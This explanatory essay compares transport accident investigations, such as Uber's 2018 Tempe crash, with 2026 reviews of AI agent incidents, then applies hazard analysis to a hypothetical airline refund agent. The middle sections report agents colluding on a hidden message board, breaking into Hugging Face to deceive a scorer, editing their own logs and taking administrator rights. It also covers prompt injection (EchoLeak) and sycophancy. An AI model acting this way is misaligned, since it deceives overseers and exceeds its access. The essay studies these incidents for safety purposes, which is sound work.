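| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and standing still by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

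The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed its classification of that object. Although she was walking steadily across the road, the software treated her after each change as a new object with no history of movement. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

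The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, and it did not brake. Uber had programmed a one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the software checked the hazard again and the operator was supposed to act, although nothing alerted her. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would slow down gently and sound an alert, which in this case came 0.2 seconds before impact.

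The pause probably contributed less to the crash than the lost history did. When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could build up. By a rough calculation from the board's figures, braking immediately within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 miles an hour. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 miles an hour. The software had to predict the woman's path earlier to avoid hitting her. When Uber later ran a newer version of the software on the same situation, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and prevented the crash.

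Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on, varying how the woman walked. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Both simulations are weaker evidence than the recorded data because they came from companies with an interest in the result, and Volvo's also assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

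### The operator, the company and the state

The operator told investigators that she had put her own phone in her purse before driving and had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. But the tablet's records showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes, and a streaming company's records showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. A camera facing her showed that she had looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down for the last time about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it.

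Investigators also checked whether an attentive driver could have seen the woman. Four nights after the crash, a police officer of about her height stood on the road in dark clothes with a bicycle while another officer slowly drove the same car towards the spot. The driver could see the standing officer from 637 feet away. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

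The board then asked why the operator had been inattentive. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and people who monitor a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, which the board calls automation complacency. Uber had put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person, partly to run more cars. The company rarely checked the video of its operators, and mostly did so after somebody had reported a problem. These checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. There is no sign that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings.

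Those 18 cases were better precursors than the company's record of collisions. Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, but in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. The cars had also driven this route about 50,000 times. Even if nobody had died on those trips, the 3/n rule would only have supported a rate below about one death in 17,000 trips, and the trips with two people on board are weak evidence of the risk with one.

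Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. Arizona held companies that tested with a person in the car only to the rules for ordinary traffic, and it had not changed this by the time of the report. The federal road safety regulator asked developers for a safety self-assessment but did not require one.

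The board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency, followed by the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The statement omits the software's errors, although the report discusses them at length. The omission is defensible, because everyone expected an experimental system to make mistakes and the operator was there to catch them. But Uber had chosen to rely on the operator alone, even though operators were known to fail in this way. Readers who see only the first sentence of the board's conclusion will blame the operator, who had the least influence over that choice.

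In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber.

The investigation had practical effects before it ended. The board's staff told Uber about problems as they found them. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 at no more than 25 miles an hour, with two people in the car, Volvo's emergency braking on and the one-second pause removed. Pennsylvania officials told the investigators that the crash had strongly influenced the state's testing guidance, published in July 2018. The final report made six recommendations, including that Arizona require developers to apply for permission to test and that it have experts review the applications.

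### Driver assistance and robotaxis

The board had already found complacency in two crashes of Tesla cars using Autopilot, which steers and brakes but needs an attentive driver. One car hit a lorry near Williston, Florida, in 2016, and the other hit a parked fire engine in Culver City, California, in January 2018. In both cases it found that the driver had relied too much on Autopilot and that the system's design had allowed this.

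More recently, the board investigated two crashes involving a system that requires even less of the driver. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. In early 2024, Ford cars using it hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people in all.

In January 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation into Waymo's robotaxis, which had repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off in Austin, Texas. Waymo had changed its software to prevent this, but the school district reported more cases afterwards. Nobody had been hurt, so the board was investigating precursors to an accident before one had happened. Because there is no driver in the car, the investigators also have to look for causes in the software and the company from the start.

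### OpenAI's own inquiry

OpenAI was slow to discover what its agents had done. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to find evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July. These dates come from the report OpenAI published on 26 August, as covered in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

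According to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026), a monitoring tool alerted staff on 27 June to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. About a month earlier, a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

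Some of this may be excusable in hindsight, since OpenAI was running a great many agents, but the staff on call did investigate the alert of 27 June. They traced it to the agents and let the test continue. An investigator from a transport board would ask what rules the staff were following, who could have overruled them and what they thought the agents might do next.

The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, which gave OpenAI another chance to address it. The company opened a security investigation, paused some tests and replaced the affected system. The replacement also erased the messages the agents had left there. OpenAI allowed testing to restart on 7 July, and by 8 July new agents were communicating with one another again. The company had removed one place where agents left messages without addressing whatever led agents to look for one.

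The company also looked for causes in training. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken, and some received rewards for results obtained this way. Rewarding a model during training makes it more likely to repeat what it did. This is probably the most useful finding for preventing another incident, but it is also the one outsiders have been least able to check.

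Forlini noted that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. The company may have had legal reasons for caution, since Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena that week and other states had asked it to preserve documents. The law that keeps the transport board's reports out of civil lawsuits doesn't cover a company's account of its own conduct or a private review of that conduct.

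### The outside review

OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do without human help, to review the agents' behaviour. METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, together with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the review in unusual detail.

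On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI had asked for the last one. The formal period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. The agents had used such message boards since May and broke into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both matters were outside the scope. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

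The company under investigation had therefore helped decide where the investigation would stop. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that agents had been trained to collaborate with each other in certain cases, which could explain why so many joined in. A transport investigator would have pursued this, but Wijk and colleagues could only record the remark.

The investigators still found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The test's designers estimated that perhaps 30 to 40 percent of its tasks could not be done in the permitted way, and agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat.

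The reviewers also found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to deceive an automatic scorer, whereas early reports had assumed that they wanted to steal the answers to the test. The agents had already worked out how to produce answers within hours of finding one another, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the answers they already had would have earned full marks.

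### Transcripts as evidence

Investigators of the EgyptAir crash could describe what the pilot did but never found out why. An AI agent leaves investigators more evidence, because its transcript lists its actions and often includes a chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Wijk and colleagues relied largely on this reasoning to explain the agent's motive. Such reasoning is good evidence but not proof, because it can leave out things that influenced the model's behaviour.

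At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way would make attacking look more common than it was. On the third visit the reviewers received another 1,196, selected by whether an agent had interacted with the main message board. After removing duplicates, they had about 1,300. To see what was missing, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board.

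The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the reviewers reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. In the Tempe case, the car had recorded precise times, and the board could compare Uber's data with data from Volvo's separate recorders. The closest equivalent to those recorders in the OpenAI case was Hugging Face's own records. Hugging Face reported that it had cut off the agents on 13 July, which matched the transcripts.

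Some of the agents had also altered their own records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained passages that did not match what the agent had done. The agents seem to have been trying to fool the scorer rather than a human reader. All the alterations the reviewers found were small, obvious tests. The reviewers looked for more serious ones and found none, but they could not rule them out because a really good alteration would leave no trace.

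It was also uncertain whether the message board had been preserved intact. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it, so they could have changed or deleted messages before it was copied. The reviewers thought this unlikely.

Unlike an aircraft with its flight recorder, an AI agent with enough access can edit its own logs. Companies that want usable evidence after an incident therefore need to keep a copy of the logs where agents can't reach it.

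Most transcripts were also far too long for anyone to read in full, with many running to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. The reviewers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that took time to notice. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

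The AI agents that read the transcripts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change as a harmless one, and the AI-written summary did not make the deception clear. The reviewers saw no sign that the AI readers had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. They could not have covered the material in the time they had without AI, but models from another developer would have been less likely to share the attackers' tendencies.

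The most serious gap was that Wijk and colleagues could not use the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible safety measure, but it ruled out the most informative kind of test, which was to put the model back in the same situation, change one condition and see whether it behaved differently. Investigators of the Dali's blackout had been able to repeat it on the ship itself.

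### Whether the review was independent

| | Tempe | OpenAI and Hugging Face, outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Board specialists in several fields, with four parties | Three AI researchers |
| Access | By law | By OpenAI's invitation |
| Time | 20 months | Six days on site, with a report four weeks after the first visit began |
| Main evidence | The car, the road, data, video, phone records, interviews | Transcripts, messages, conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
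| Scope | Chosen by the board | Seven agreed questions |
| Publication | Approved by the board | Subject to OpenAI's right to remove non-public information |
| Causes | From the operator up to the state government | The agents' reasoning and the test, but not training or safeguards |

Critics said that no other industry would call this an independent investigation. They thought the team was too small, the period too short and the questions too narrow. Above all, they objected to OpenAI's control over the text. The company could remove anything that was not already public, except the scope and terms of the review. For example, it allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the reviewers had to paraphrase others. Critics also pointed out that METR's access to the next incident depends on staying on good terms with the company.

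Wijk and colleagues wrote that they had been aware they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. But they stood by their conclusions. They had taken no fee, and they stated that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

OpenAI did give the reviewers more than it had promised. The original plan was for two days on site, but after the reviewers wrote in draft reports that their evidence had gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, gave them about 1,000 more transcripts and let them run their analysis ten times as fast. The reviewers called the exercise an excellent precedent, and it did go further than earlier practice, when AI companies mostly investigated such incidents themselves.

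The critics are right that the review was not independent, at least by the standards of a transport board. The reviewers seem to have reached their own conclusions, but they could not choose the questions, demand evidence or publish whatever they thought the public needed. The NTSB also depends on manufacturers for technical knowledge, but manufacturers cannot edit the NTSB's reports. The review was still useful, because without it the public would have had only OpenAI's account of what its agents were trying to do.

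The team's members knew a great deal about AI, but the team also had no one assigned to study how people at OpenAI made decisions. The Columbia board had a group that studied NASA's history and culture. A similar group at OpenAI might have started by examining the decision of 27 June.

### What METR says an investigation needs

Shortly before it began work at OpenAI, METR asked companies to keep track of incidents in which agents deliberately act against their users' intentions. It had recently documented 44 of these at several companies. It also asked companies to investigate the worst incidents thoroughly, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal.

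METR wants investigators to establish first what happened: which models were involved, under what conditions, with what safeguards, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. It also wants them to find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the root cause by trying to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and finding out whether it had appeared suddenly. Finally, they would judge whether the company's planned remedy would deal with the cause.

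| What METR says investigators need | What the reviewers had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the incident took place | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, as training was out of scope |
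| Ideally, ablation tests | None |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

An ablation test means retraining a model without part of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. It is the counterfactual test carried out as an experiment. It would be expensive for a large model, and it could mislead if several parts of the training had each been enough to produce the behaviour, as with the lorry's two brake faults.

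METR's list covers the model more thoroughly than the company. Apart from the interviews, nearly everything on it concerns transcripts, training and the behaviour of agents. In the Tempe investigation, the board's most useful findings included how many people Uber put in a car and how rarely it checked its videos. The equivalent records at an AI company would cover staffing, alerts, deadlines and the decisions to restart tests.

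On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what people had observed AI systems doing (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

### The Anthropic inquiry

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search about 141,000 of its own transcripts using AI. Anthropic found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems during a test, and described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July.

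In August, while preparing transcripts for an outside review by METR, Anthropic staff found a set that the first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Preparing for the review had therefore led staff to find another incident before the reviewers reported anything.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed these. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is reassuring, but the review shares a weakness with OpenAI's, because a Claude model was judging the behaviour of Claude models.

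The same outside partner built the tests in all four incidents. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The incidents may therefore not be four independent pieces of evidence about the models, since they may reflect one supplier's set-up just as much. It is also still unclear why the models carried on, which an investigation of their behaviour could explain.

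Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 9 September, in the same document. The terms of such agreements matter as much as the access they give, and two other METR reviews for the company show how those terms can vary. Both concern Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, not the four incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither. The reviewers had started before the company announced wider access for independent evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

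The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published in November and drew on extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR had the right to reveal that it had done so and whether any finding depended on what was missing. Such disclosures let readers judge how far they are relying on the reviewers' word, even though they can't see the missing evidence. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low. They also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed one of the company's own early warning thresholds, which Anthropic had not concluded at the time.

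## Forecasting how AI deployments may fail

An investigator starts from an accident and works back to its causes. A forecaster has no accident to study, so they must first decide which outcomes to worry about and then work out how the system could produce them. Both can use many of the same tools, because an analyst can draw a control diagram or list possible causes before anything has gone wrong.

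Suppose an airline wants an AI agent to issue refunds. A second copy of the same model will check each refund before the money goes out, and a clerk will read a sample of the decisions the next day. The airline wants to know how this setup could fail, how often, and what would warn it of a failure.

### The steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on the same theory of control as CAST. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to AI systems that learn by trial and error, lists five steps.

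1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw the control structure, with the instructions that go down and the feedback that comes up.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, which are instructions or decisions that could create a hazard.
4. Work out loss scenarios, meaning the reasons why somebody or something might take those actions.
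5. Derive safety requirements that would prevent them.

The airline's losses are money paid to people who aren't owed it, and passengers left without money they are owed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains that a hazard in STPA is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. One hazard here is that the system approves refunds the airline doesn't owe. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the system must not approve such refunds.

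In this control structure, managers write the refund rules and see monthly totals. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the ticket and proposes a refund. The checker reads the same message and ticket, then approves the proposal or sends it back. The payment system pays whatever the checker approves. The clerk reads 2 percent of the decisions and can reverse a payment or suspend the agent.

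Adding the feedback shows that the airline will depend almost entirely on the clerk to learn about overpayments, because passengers complain when they receive too little but rarely when they receive too much.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways: it is missing, it does harm, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or ends too soon.

| | Agent issues a refund | Checker approves a refund | Clerk suspends the agent |
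|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | A stranded passenger gets nothing | A valid refund never goes out | The clerk sees a pattern of wrong refunds but lets the agent carry on |
| Harmful | The agent pays a claim the airline doesn't owe | The checker approves that claim | The clerk stops a working agent during mass cancellations |
| Wrong time | The agent refunds a delayed flight before anyone has cancelled it | The approval comes after the money has gone | The clerk acts a week after fraudsters found a gap |
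| Wrong duration | The agent retries a payment that went through, and pays twice | An old approval stays valid for a second payment | The clerk lifts the suspension before anyone has fixed the fault |

The analyst then asks how each of these could happen. The checker might approve a bad claim because both copies misunderstand the same fare rule. Both copies might read instructions to an AI hidden in the customer's message. Both might consult a ticket database that wrongly shows a flight as cancelled. Or the managers might have changed the rules and updated only the agent's instructions. The first three would cause both the agent and the checker to fail.

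These scenarios suggest that an ordinary program, which no message can manipulate, should refuse any refund larger than the fare. They also suggest that the checker should receive the ticket and the proposal but not the customer's message, and that every rule change should reach both copies.

STPA also works on tools unrelated to payments. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to software that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis. The controllers are the model, a layer that validates the output, a voting step, a gate that controls exports, and the engineer on call. The unsafe actions include calling the model without logging the call and emailing a report with unresolved validation errors. Testing the model alone would not reveal either problem, because both occur in the software around it.

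STPA is a worst-case method, so it lists many things that could happen but doesn't give their probabilities. An airline with a small budget still has to decide which to address first.

### Causes, and the data that would reveal them

The fourth step requires the analyst to think of causes, and a safety engineer new to AI may not know many. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) provides a framework designed for investigating incidents that also works as a checklist before they happen. The paper defines an incident more narrowly than most safety investigators do, as an event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm.

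The framework covers three kinds of cause. System factors are fixed parts of the agent: its training data, learning methods, standing instructions, and scaffolding, which is the ordinary code connecting the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the particular job, including the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Ezell and colleagues borrowed these four functions from research on human error, but they don't claim an agent has a human-like mind.

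| Kind of cause | Examples in the refund system | Data that would help reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | Training that rewarded pleasing the customer; standing instructions that omit a fare rule | Scaffolding logs, system documentation, a record of every change |
| Contextual factor | A hidden instruction in a message; an out-of-date ticket record | Customers' messages, information from outside sources, the state and errors of each tool |
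| Cognitive error | Overlooking the fare class; mistaking a delay for a cancellation; paying when in doubt; paying twice | The model's written reasoning, its replies and actions, and the time of each |

The data in the last row also help with the other two kinds of cause, so they are the most useful to keep.

A flaw called EchoLeak shows how hard it is to explain a failure without such data. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential information, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. Using public information, Ezell and colleagues could suggest a factor of each kind, but they could not tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a genuine request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. These two problems need different fixes. The model's written reasoning might indicate which one occurred, though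 it wouldn't be proof.

Full records don't guarantee an explanation either. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it flatter its users. OpenAI had all its own data but could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the flattery.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep complete logs by default, and keep them longer when agents do things like make purchases. At the time, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and stored nothing for some customers by agreement. An airline that discovers a fraud in a quarterly audit will need records more than 30 days old.

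### What a second copy is worth

Suppose each copy misjudges 1 request in 100. If their errors were independent, both would misjudge the same request 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose 30 percent of each copy's errors have causes that affect both. By the beta-factor formula that engineers use for backup generators, the chance that both are wrong is 0.3 × 0.01 + (0.7 × 0.01)², or 0.003049. That is about 1 in 328, roughly 30 times the chance if their errors were independent.

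| Arrangement | Errors that get through, per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 100 |
| Agent and checker, 30 percent of errors shared | 30 |
| The same, but each copy errs half as often | 15 |
| A different model as checker, 10 percent shared | 11 |
| Independent errors | 1 |

The checker therefore removes about two thirds of the errors, although the airline may have expected 99 percent. In this example, using a checker with different weaknesses reduces errors more than halving the error rate of both copies.

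The clerk's review would miss most of these errors. If the airline gets 10,000 requests a month, the clerk reads 200 decisions, which have a less than even chance of including any of the 30 errors. By the 3/n rule, finding no errors in 200 decisions shows only that the error rate is probably below 1.5 percent, which is five times the true rate. If the clerk read only the cases in which the two copies disagreed, the clerk would see none of the 30 errors, because the copies agree on all of them.

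The 30 percent is invented, but the airline could measure the real figure by running both copies on old claims with known answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable measure, which is the share of answer pairs in which both models give the same wrong answer, out of all pairs in which at least one model is wrong. In the refund example, that share would be about 18 percent if the copies gave the same wrong answer whenever both were wrong.

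Studies suggest that different models often make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 percent, against 90.5 percent for the best single model, though some of that gap may only reflect weaker models outvoting better ones. All 15 failed on 1.6 percent of the questions, which is stronger evidence of shared errors. If each model had independently been wrong 30 percent of the time, all 15 would have failed together on about 1 question in 70 million. Some of the questions may have been faulty, which would itself be a shared cause of failure.

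Using a model from another company to check an AI system's output may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer 99.87 percent of the time when both were wrong. For two related Llama models, the figure was 97 percent. More accurate models also shared more of their errors. An upgrade could therefore reduce the number of errors while increasing the proportion that the checker misses.

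A model's confidence doesn't reliably show whether its answer is right, either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from two companies all got 6 of 46 science questions wrong, and most of the wrong answers shared by models from both companies were given confidently. The sample is too small to estimate how often this happens.

All these studies compared different models on test questions. Two copies of one model would probably share more of their errors. The review of the Hugging Face incident suggested this, because AI readers adopted the point of view of agents built on the same model. Giving the copies different information may reduce the overlap in their errors.

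### Teams of agents

Many deployments use more than two agents, for example one to plan, several to do the work and one to check it. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues had experts study five open-source systems working on 150 tasks, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The experts found fourteen failure modes in three groups: poor design and instructions, agents working at cross purposes, and weak checking of results. Agents ignored their roles, repeated work and lost track of the conversation. Clearer roles and better coordination were not enough to solve these failures.

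*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that the collection later grew to more than 1,600 records from seven systems. It also cites Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models alone would not prevent every failure, because capable individuals can still fail in a badly designed organisation. The models they studied date from 2025 or earlier, so today's probably make fewer simple mistakes, but a new model doesn't remove bad instructions or missing checks, which are faults in the team's design.

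*The Six Sigma Agent* proposes having several agents do the same step and accepting the answer they agree on. This should catch random slips. But it does little about a misunderstanding that all the agents share, as the vote on Colombian law showed.

*Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) reports that any one system tends to fail in a few recurring ways. That is encouraging for an airline, since last month's faults may be a fair guide to next month's until somebody changes the system. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes categories of failure that could help detect trouble early, drawn from conversations that ended in a wrong answer. Using them as warning signs would also require knowing how often they occur in conversations that end in a right answer.

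### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a person at the company that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes these checks as a precaution from the early days of the service.

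Waymo (2026) gave the timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service. Some lights were out by noon, and for about five hours the cars had no notable difficulty. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above normal, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, people had to retrieve the car.

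All these figures come from Waymo. In the company's favour, not every stop was related to a dark traffic light, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But when the commission asked how long the stops lasted, Waymo said only that they lasted at least two minutes, though the full duration would matter a great deal to a fire crew stuck behind a car. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

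The power cut was a common cause, because it led many cars to request help at about the same time. The queue of requests then helped the problem spread. Suppose 20 people can each answer one request a minute. If 19 evenly spaced requests arrive each minute, nobody waits long. If 25 arrive each minute, the queue grows by five every minute, and after an hour a car joining it waits 15 minutes.

Stopped cars also blocked one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if remote helpers treat each car separately.

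Testing one car at a time would not have revealed this, because a car that stopped and waited was working as its designers intended. In STPA, a late confirmation is an unsafe control action, and an analyst who listed it would have had to ask what could delay many confirmations at once. This is easy to see in hindsight. Philip Koopman, who researches the safety of self-driving cars, called the event an "operational management failure".

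Waymo's robotaxi stalls after the San Francisco power outage had precursors. City officials recorded dozens of cases in which driverless cars stopped unexpectedly and held up traffic before the commission approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Fire crews and police had warned about delays.

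Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. These are sensible remedies for power cuts, but other things can stop a fleet. In holiday gridlock in July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November the company paused its service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The triggers had little in common, but each created the same hazard of several cars stopped in traffic that nobody could move quickly. An analysis that starts from this hazard has a better chance of covering the next trigger than one that starts from power cuts.

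### Precursors worth logging

Waymo's new alert watches for a precursor, and the airline can do the same. For the refund system, the log should include:

- wrong refunds that the checker stopped, and those that both copies approved and the clerk found
- refunds that went out while the checker was unavailable
- ticket look-ups that failed or returned old data, and what the agent did next
- messages containing instructions to an AI, even if both copies ignored them
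- groups of customers making claims in nearly the same words
- the number of decisions waiting for the clerk, and the time spent on each
- every change to the model, its instructions or the refund rules

The airline can rank these by how much protection was left, as the nuclear regulator ranks its precursors. If the checker is unavailable for a day, errors get through about three times as often as usual, which is bad but limited. A wrong refund that both copies approved and the clerk found by chance is more worrying. Because the clerk reads only 2 percent of the decisions, each wrong refund the clerk finds suggests that about 49 others went unnoticed.

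Few AI companies seem to collect such events in a way others could learn from. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although established high-risk industries have such systems. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. An airline that relies only on automatic monitors may miss a similar share.

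### Where the probabilities come from

Probabilistic risk assessment, the method behind the nuclear regulator's plant models, works for a reactor because engineers have records of how often parts such as diesel generators fail. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain that the method is harder to apply to an AI model because nobody can divide the model into components with known failure rates, developers keep changing it, and it may fail in a way that no engineer anticipated.

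Their version begins by listing hazards under four headings: the system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. For each feature, the assessors ask what harm could follow if it were as strong as possible. They consider harm from competence as well as incompetence, so the refund agent could cause harm by misreading a rule or by being very good at persuading passengers to give up a claim. They then trace the steps from each feature to a harm.

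Assessors estimate the probabilities mostly by judgement. They use reference tables and any available test results to help them choose a band for likelihood and another for severity, each roughly a factor of ten wide. They must write down their assumptions, which lets others challenge them. The result is a report card of estimated risks.

Wide probability ranges can reflect uncertainty accurately, but they soon become uninformative when combined. If a harm requires three steps and each probability could be anywhere within a factor of ten, the highest estimate for the whole path is 1,000 times the lowest. Replacing judgement with measurement is therefore worthwhile wherever possible. The airline can measure how often the agent errs on old claims, but it can only guess how soon somebody will publish a message that tricks the agent.

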